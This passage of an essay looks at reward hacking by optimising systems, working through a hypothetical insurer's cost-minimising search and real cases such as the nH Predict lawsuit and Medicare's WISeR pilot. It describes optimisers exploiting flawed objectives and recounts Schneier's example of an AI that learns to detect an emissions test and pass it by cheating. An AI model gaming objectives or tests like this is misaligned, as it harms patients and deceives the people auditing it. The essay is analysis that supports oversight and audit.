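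These results somewhat overstate the method's practical performance, because the table uses the penalty strength that did best on the true goal, which a real designer couldn't measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, also consider the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They assume that the true goal could be any function with the stated correlation, and train the policy against the least favourable one. Their method did better in the worst case in all five of their test environments.

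If the insurer now pays for the drug every time, the χ² penalty on denying it is infinite, but so is the penalty on refusing the useless scan. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the general problem with a related penalty, which limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. If the insurer already denies the drug, staying close to the current policy protects the denial. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded from SocioHack that such restraints narrow or slow the search for loopholes without changing its objective.

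### Penalties for changing the environment

Other penalties target changes to the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the best-known version, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a harmless baseline action, such as doing nothing, and a set of auxiliary goals. The score of an action a becomes

R(a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)| / scale,

where R is the ordinary objective, a₀ is the baseline action, and Qᵢ is how well the system could still achieve auxiliary goal i afterwards. Lehman's robot would lose points for breaking the vase if one of the goals required an intact vase.

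Choosing the goals is difficult for the insurer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that this method protects the system's own future options. A patient's death may leave most of the insurer's options unchanged. The penalty would apply to the death if one of the goals were to keep that patient alive, but then somebody has already thought of the harm and could penalise it directly.

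The penalty also counts changes in both directions, to avoid giving the system a reason to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. If the insurer denied the drug by default, starting to cover it would change how long patients could live as much as taking it away would, so the penalty for saving 2,249 people would be the same as for letting them die.

### Withholding information from the optimiser

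A search can't single out patients by facts it doesn't have. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out what is lost by withholding such facts. In their economic model, a designer lets an AI system choose whom to treat without knowing whether the system's objective is to help or to harm. Treating someone who benefits is worth 1, treating someone who is harmed is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer can limit what the inputs reveal and fix the share of each group that gets treatment.

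In one example, four people in nine would benefit. If the system has unlimited information and must treat four-ninths of the group, the average payoff is 4/9 at best, when it treats exactly the right people, and −4/9 at worst. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case values this at −1/9 and would rather treat nobody. Suppose instead that the system can use its inputs to identify people who will certainly benefit, but can't pick out any subgroup in which fewer than a third would. If it treats a sixth of the group, the average payoff is 1/6 at best and −1/18 at worst. The same designer values this at 1/36 and would use the system.

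The best restriction treats proof of benefit and proof of harm differently. Where a treatment helps fewer than half of a group, the designer should allow inputs that prove someone will benefit and may want to restrict those that prove someone will be harmed. Where it helps more than half, the reverse applies. With unlimited information there is no such advantage, and every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst.

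An invented version of the insurer's case shows the same trade-off. Suppose half of 10,000 patients have a 4% annual risk of death with or without the drug. The other half have a 16% risk without it and a 4% risk with it. Doctors have required the insurer to cover 80% of the patients, so the search chooses 2,000 to refuse. If it has data on severity, it refuses only patients from the second half, because each refusal there saves about $18,900, and about 794 extra people die over five years. Without that data, it chooses at random, and about 397 extra people die. Someone using the same data to protect patients would refuse only those the drug doesn't help, which would cause no extra deaths.

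Without the doctors' 80% rule, the search could refuse the drug to everyone, which requires no information about individual patients. Fudenberg and Liang include fixed treatment rates partly because totals are easier to audit than individual decisions. Their model also assumes that the designer doesn't know the system's objective. But the insurer knows that its search minimises payouts, so it should change that objective first.

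### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What someone must know beforehand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Price on deaths | How many deaths each policy causes, and a price high enough for the horizon | Unlisted harms, and deaths that save more than the price |
| Limit on deaths | The death rate among the patients affected | Deaths below the limit, and other harms |
| Path-specific objective | The causal paths, and survival under a default policy | Deaths that a policy causes while saving money in another way |
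| Context swapping | How often the search compares policies, and enough similar groups to rotate | The same deaths, and gradual changes that occur without any incentive |
| Short horizon | When the harm starts to pay | Harm that pays at once, and the loss of slow benefits |
| Approval of each step | An overseer who can judge a step without seeing its outcome | Harmful steps that the overseer approves |
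| Stopping short of the optimum | How much saving is enough | Harmful policies that save a modest amount |
| Staying close to the current policy | That the current policy is acceptable | Harm the current policy already does, and useful changes it blocks |
| Penalty for changing the environment | A harmless baseline, the right auxiliary goals and a weight | Harm that affects none of those goals |
| Withholding information | Which inputs reveal whom a refusal would hurt | Flat refusals, and the loss of good targeting |

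## Health insurers: what is known and who can audit them

The insurer that saves money through deaths is hypothetical, but real insurers use software to help decide what care they pay for. Two American cases, a lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict and a Medicare pilot called WISeR, have produced court filings, government letters and early results. No published finding from either case shows a system selecting a policy because patients died. But neither the lawsuit nor the main study of the pilot would reveal whether any savings came from deaths, because the lawsuit is about who made the coverage decisions and the study counted procedures.

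### nH Predict and the Lokken case

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020, uses the tool for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans.

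In May 2022 Gene Lokken, aged 91, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. The family paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but it denies all liability.

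The plaintiffs also allege that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports a second allegation, that more than 80% of appeals succeeded against refusals of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval of care before the patient gets it.

The first figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't support the "90% error rate" that people online cite. Suppose the insurer denies coverage to 10,000 patients. If 0.2% of them appeal and 90% of those win, there are 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true rate below 90%. An auditor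 could have doctors review a random sample of 400 denials that nobody appealed, which would give the error rate among them to within about five percentage points.

The industry-wide figures have the same gap. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation. By Potter's figures, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. That means at least 307,000 refusals were reversed and about 2.8 million were never appealed.

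The news outlet STAT reported that managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages. If the report is right, managers turned a forecast into a goal for staff. They would also have made the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the records would include stays that staff had cut to match it.

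### The company's answer

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't refuse it. Any case that might end in a denial goes to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict. The tool's estimates help staff plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time.

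Coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay. Even if everything else in the company's account is true, this could affect when patients lose coverage. Suppose two patients each need 30 days of care, and the tool estimates 15 days for one and 28 for the other. If coordinators schedule their reviews around those estimates, the first patient risks a denial almost two weeks earlier, and the physician who signs it may never have seen the estimate. An auditor could test for this by checking whether patients with shorter estimates lose coverage sooner than similar patients with longer ones.

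The auditor should also find out how the tool's developers handled the records of patients who died in a facility, because death cuts a stay short. Suppose that of 100 similar patients, 80 went home after 30 days and 20 died after ten. The average stay is 26 days, four days less than the survivors needed. A model trained on such records without separating out the deaths would give its most misleading estimates for the frailest patients. No public evidence shows that nH Predict has this fault, but the information needed to rule it out hasn't been published.

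### What the court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. The claims for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract survived. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, which a court can determine without deciding whether any patient needed more care.

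The next important ruling came on 9 March 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) settled much of what the company had to give the plaintiffs as evidence.

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and its expected benefits | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
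| Projected savings on care after hospital | Its general revenue, profits and valuation |
| Its AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Pay, evaluation and disciplinary records of staff who recommend coverage | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

The documents in the left-hand column should show what the company wanted from the tool and what it rewarded its staff for. To check how the model handles deaths, an auditor would need the data and rules in the right-hand column. The court decided only that these weren't relevant to a contract dispute.

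The order also cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. No court has ruled on the cause of the increase. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and its software at the same time, so the figure can't show which of them raised the rate.

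UnitedHealth had until 29 April 2026 to produce the documents. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let the company amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) sets out the theory that members overpaid for plans that promised human review. UnitedHealth wants to use the amendment to answer that theory with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't reopen prices that a regulator has reviewed.

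As of October, the latest entry in Georgetown Law's list of filings was another scheduling order, dated 18 September 2026. The list shows no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court could award them part of their premiums without considering whether anyone died sooner.

Humana and Cigna face similar suits. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) responds to allegations about the same tool. Cigna's case concerns a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If that is true, requiring a doctor to sign every denial does not protect patients unless the doctor also has time to read the file.

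### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. Since January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model has required it for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The services include steroid injections in the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Six private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, invited them to use AI.

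The pilot is a useful comparison with the hypothetical insurer because of how these companies are paid. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that the companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". If a vendor tuned its software to maximise this pay, the objective would treat a useful procedure that the patient gave up on the same as a useless one.

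The case of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, shows how a patient might give up on treatment. Curry had been driving two and a half hours every quarter for a spinal injection. In February the clinic said that the injection now needed approval, so Curry had to make the trip again about a month later. The clinic then asked for a third visit to fill in a form about how Curry felt, and Curry hadn't gone. One case can't show how common this is, but it does show how paperwork can save an insurer money whether or not the treatment works.

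This path pays immediately, so a short horizon would not protect patients. But the vendors have much less to gain from deaths than the hypothetical insurer does. Most of these services relieve symptoms rather than prolong life. A vendor also earns nothing when a patient's death removes the need for other care, and it loses any future requests it could have refused. The auditor should still ask how the formula treats a patient who dies while waiting for a decision, since that request won't lead to a paid claim either.

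CMS built in two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a vendor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard is weak if few patients appeal. If a vendor earns $100 for a denial that any appeal would overturn, and 12% of patients appeal, as in Medicare Advantage, the vendor keeps the money 88% of the time. Wrongful denials would stop being profitable on average only if the vendor lost about $730 on each successful appeal, on top of the forfeited payment.

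### Early results from the pilot

Researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota found that use of the targeted services dropped immediately (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that in the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services outside the pilot didn't change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

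The counts came from a database that isn't limited to people on Medicare, so the fall among patients the pilot covers may have been larger. Levin-Scherz describes all the procedures as low-value, but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. The study doesn't show whether those patients were the ones who went without. A fall of 20% could mean that reviewers stopped the least useful fifth of procedures, or that some patients gave up.

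Government records are less favourable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot and released about 1,000 pages in September. In the EFF article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes that the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm. These reports are a reason to investigate, but they don't by themselves establish that the pilot caused the harm.

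A second batch, made public on 27 October, contains letters that CMS sent between January and March. Hanson reports that the agency confronted four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. These letters are stronger evidence of trouble because they come from the agency that designed the pilot and had reason to want it to succeed. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS in June asking for more data.

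### The case for automated review

Some of the care that insurers refuse is useless or unsafe, and stopping a pointless operation spares the patient its risks. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a reason to order more services. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, accepts this as the argument for WISeR, although she judges the pilot's first seven months harshly. UnitedHealth points out that Congress created private Medicare plans partly to control costs, and that CMS regards such reviews as an important way to reduce inappropriate care.

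AI could also make the process faster. Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues examined its use in a *Health Affairs* article, summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorisation requests between 2019 and 2023, so software could approve the clear cases at once and leave human reviewers more time for the difficult ones. Insurers refuse some requests only because information is missing, and AI could help doctors' offices send complete records. It could also help patients write appeals.

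The first of these uses is the easiest to defend, because software that can approve requests but never refuse them can't directly save money by withholding care. An auditor would only need to check that the people handling the remaining requests hadn't become stricter.

Mello and colleagues also describe how automated review can go wrong. Human reviewers may lack the time, expertise or incentive to question a recommendation. Patients can't easily challenge a decision that nobody can explain. Tools that estimate when someone can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have information on whether anyone at home can help. Software trained on an insurer's past decisions will repeat their flaws, which is the same problem as using past costs to stand in for medical need. Consistency, which insurers often present as an advantage of automation, also means that a system makes the same mistake for every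 similar patient.

In a 2024 survey of 93 large health insurers in 16 states, 84% were using AI for some operational purpose, a category much broader than refusing claims. Mello and colleagues found no public data showing whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse for patients. Mello said insurers complain of being vilified but haven't shared the information that would support their case.

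### What American rules let auditors see

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage focus on how an insurer reaches each decision. A plan must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other qualified professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. In guidance from February 2024, CMS told plans that they may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but can't end a patient's care based on that prediction alone.

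The federal Interoperability and Prior Authorization rule, also from 2024, makes Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer publish yearly figures on prior authorisation, including the shares of requests they approve, refuse, and approve after an appeal. Outsiders can use these figures to find plans with unusual refusal rates, but the figures don't show which rule or tool led to a refusal, or what happened to the patient afterwards.

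Some states give their regulators more access. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a reviewer's automated systems at any time and forbids those systems from making denials. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 2025, lets state regulators inspect such tools and requires periodic review of their "performance, use, and outcomes". It also forbids a tool from harming patients directly or indirectly. That ban would cover the hypothetical insurer's policy, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered what the policy did.

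But federal law largely overrides state laws for Medicare Advantage, as it did in the Lokken case, and for employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

None of these rules expressly requires an insurer to compare death rates under different coverage policies. The "outcomes" in California's law could include deaths, but the law doesn't define the term that way or require a comparison group. Medicare's Health Outcomes Survey is given to a sample of each Medicare Advantage plan's members twice, two years apart, and does count a death in between as a decline in physical health. Like the study of plan closures, it can suggest that something is wrong with a whole plan but can't identify the coverage policy responsible.

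Access also depends on who runs the programme. The EFF could use public-records law to request records about WISeR because a government agency had hired the vendors, and it received the first large release about six months after suing. The Lokken plaintiffs were suing a private company and waited 28 months for an order that still excluded the data and source code.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if an insurer uses it to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life or health insurance. It also treats systems as high-risk if public authorities, or companies acting for them, use them to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. A European version of WISeR would probably fall into the second group. A private insurer's tool for reviewing claims is harder to classify, because refusing to pay for a drug is not obviously risk assessment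 or pricing.

Where the Act does apply, it goes further than the American rules. Developers must manage risks to health, monitor systems in use and report serious incidents, including deaths to which a system contributed indirectly. Authorities can demand documents and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

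The hypothetical insurer could comply with the reporting duty and still miss the deaths. A company has to report an incident when it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. To find that link, the insurer would have to compare death rates, which the Act doesn't specifically require.

European data protection law limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An insurer might therefore struggle to defend a system whose recommendations its doctors almost always sign.

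### Who is responsible when nobody knew

If a real insurer's search found the harmful policy, people would disagree about whether to blame the optimiser or the objective. The objective explains more, because a different search method would probably have found the same policy, while a search that also counted deaths might have kept the drug. But somebody chose the objective, and if the company rewards managers only for savings, the next one may be no better.

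The strongest case is for holding the firm responsible, because it decides what to count, keeps the savings, and can find out who died. With WISeR, the government shares that responsibility because it wrote the payment formula. In the Lokken case, much depends on whether managers enforced the 1% target. If they did, people turned the tool's estimate into a limit on care.

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier considered how this could happen unnoticed. He uses "hack" for an exploit that a system's rules allow but its designers did not intend or expect. For example, Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. They knew they were cheating, but an AI told to maximise an engine's performance while passing the test could find the same trick without any concept of cheating. The company might be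 pleased with the engine and never learn why it passed.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and counting deaths would expose an insurer in the same way. Prosecutors could charge people at Volkswagen because they had known about the deception, but in Schneier's version nobody has that knowledge, so prosecutors could not charge anyone on the same basis.

This matters most in criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have been aware of the risk but weren't. A manager who never thought about deaths could be negligent but not reckless. Negligence is not always a crime, and when it is, the penalties are usually lighter.

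Intent matters less in civil law. A company can break a contract without meaning to, which is one reason the Lokken plaintiffs don't have to prove that UnitedHealth wanted to harm anyone. A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable insurer would have foreseen. If published trials showed that a drug cut yearly deaths from 10% to 4%, "nobody knew" would be a poor defence for refusing to cover it. It would be a better defence for the rule that makes patients renew their approval every 30 days, because that rule's effect on deaths is much harder to predict.

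American patients often can't bring such a claim. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, blocks state lawsuits that accuse an employer's health plan of carelessly refusing coverage. Patients can usually sue only for the benefit itself. In the worked example, the benefit is a drug costing $3,000 a year, so the family of a patient who died could generally recover the price of the drug but no damages for the death.

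Once an audit shows that a policy is causing deaths, managers who keep the policy are consciously disregarding the risk, which makes their position in criminal law much worse. The firm's opponents in court may also obtain the report, as UnitedHealth found when the court ordered it to hand over its AI Review Board's papers. These risks give insurers a reason not to audit. A legal duty to count deaths would weaken that reason, because an insurer that avoided finding out would be breaking the law.
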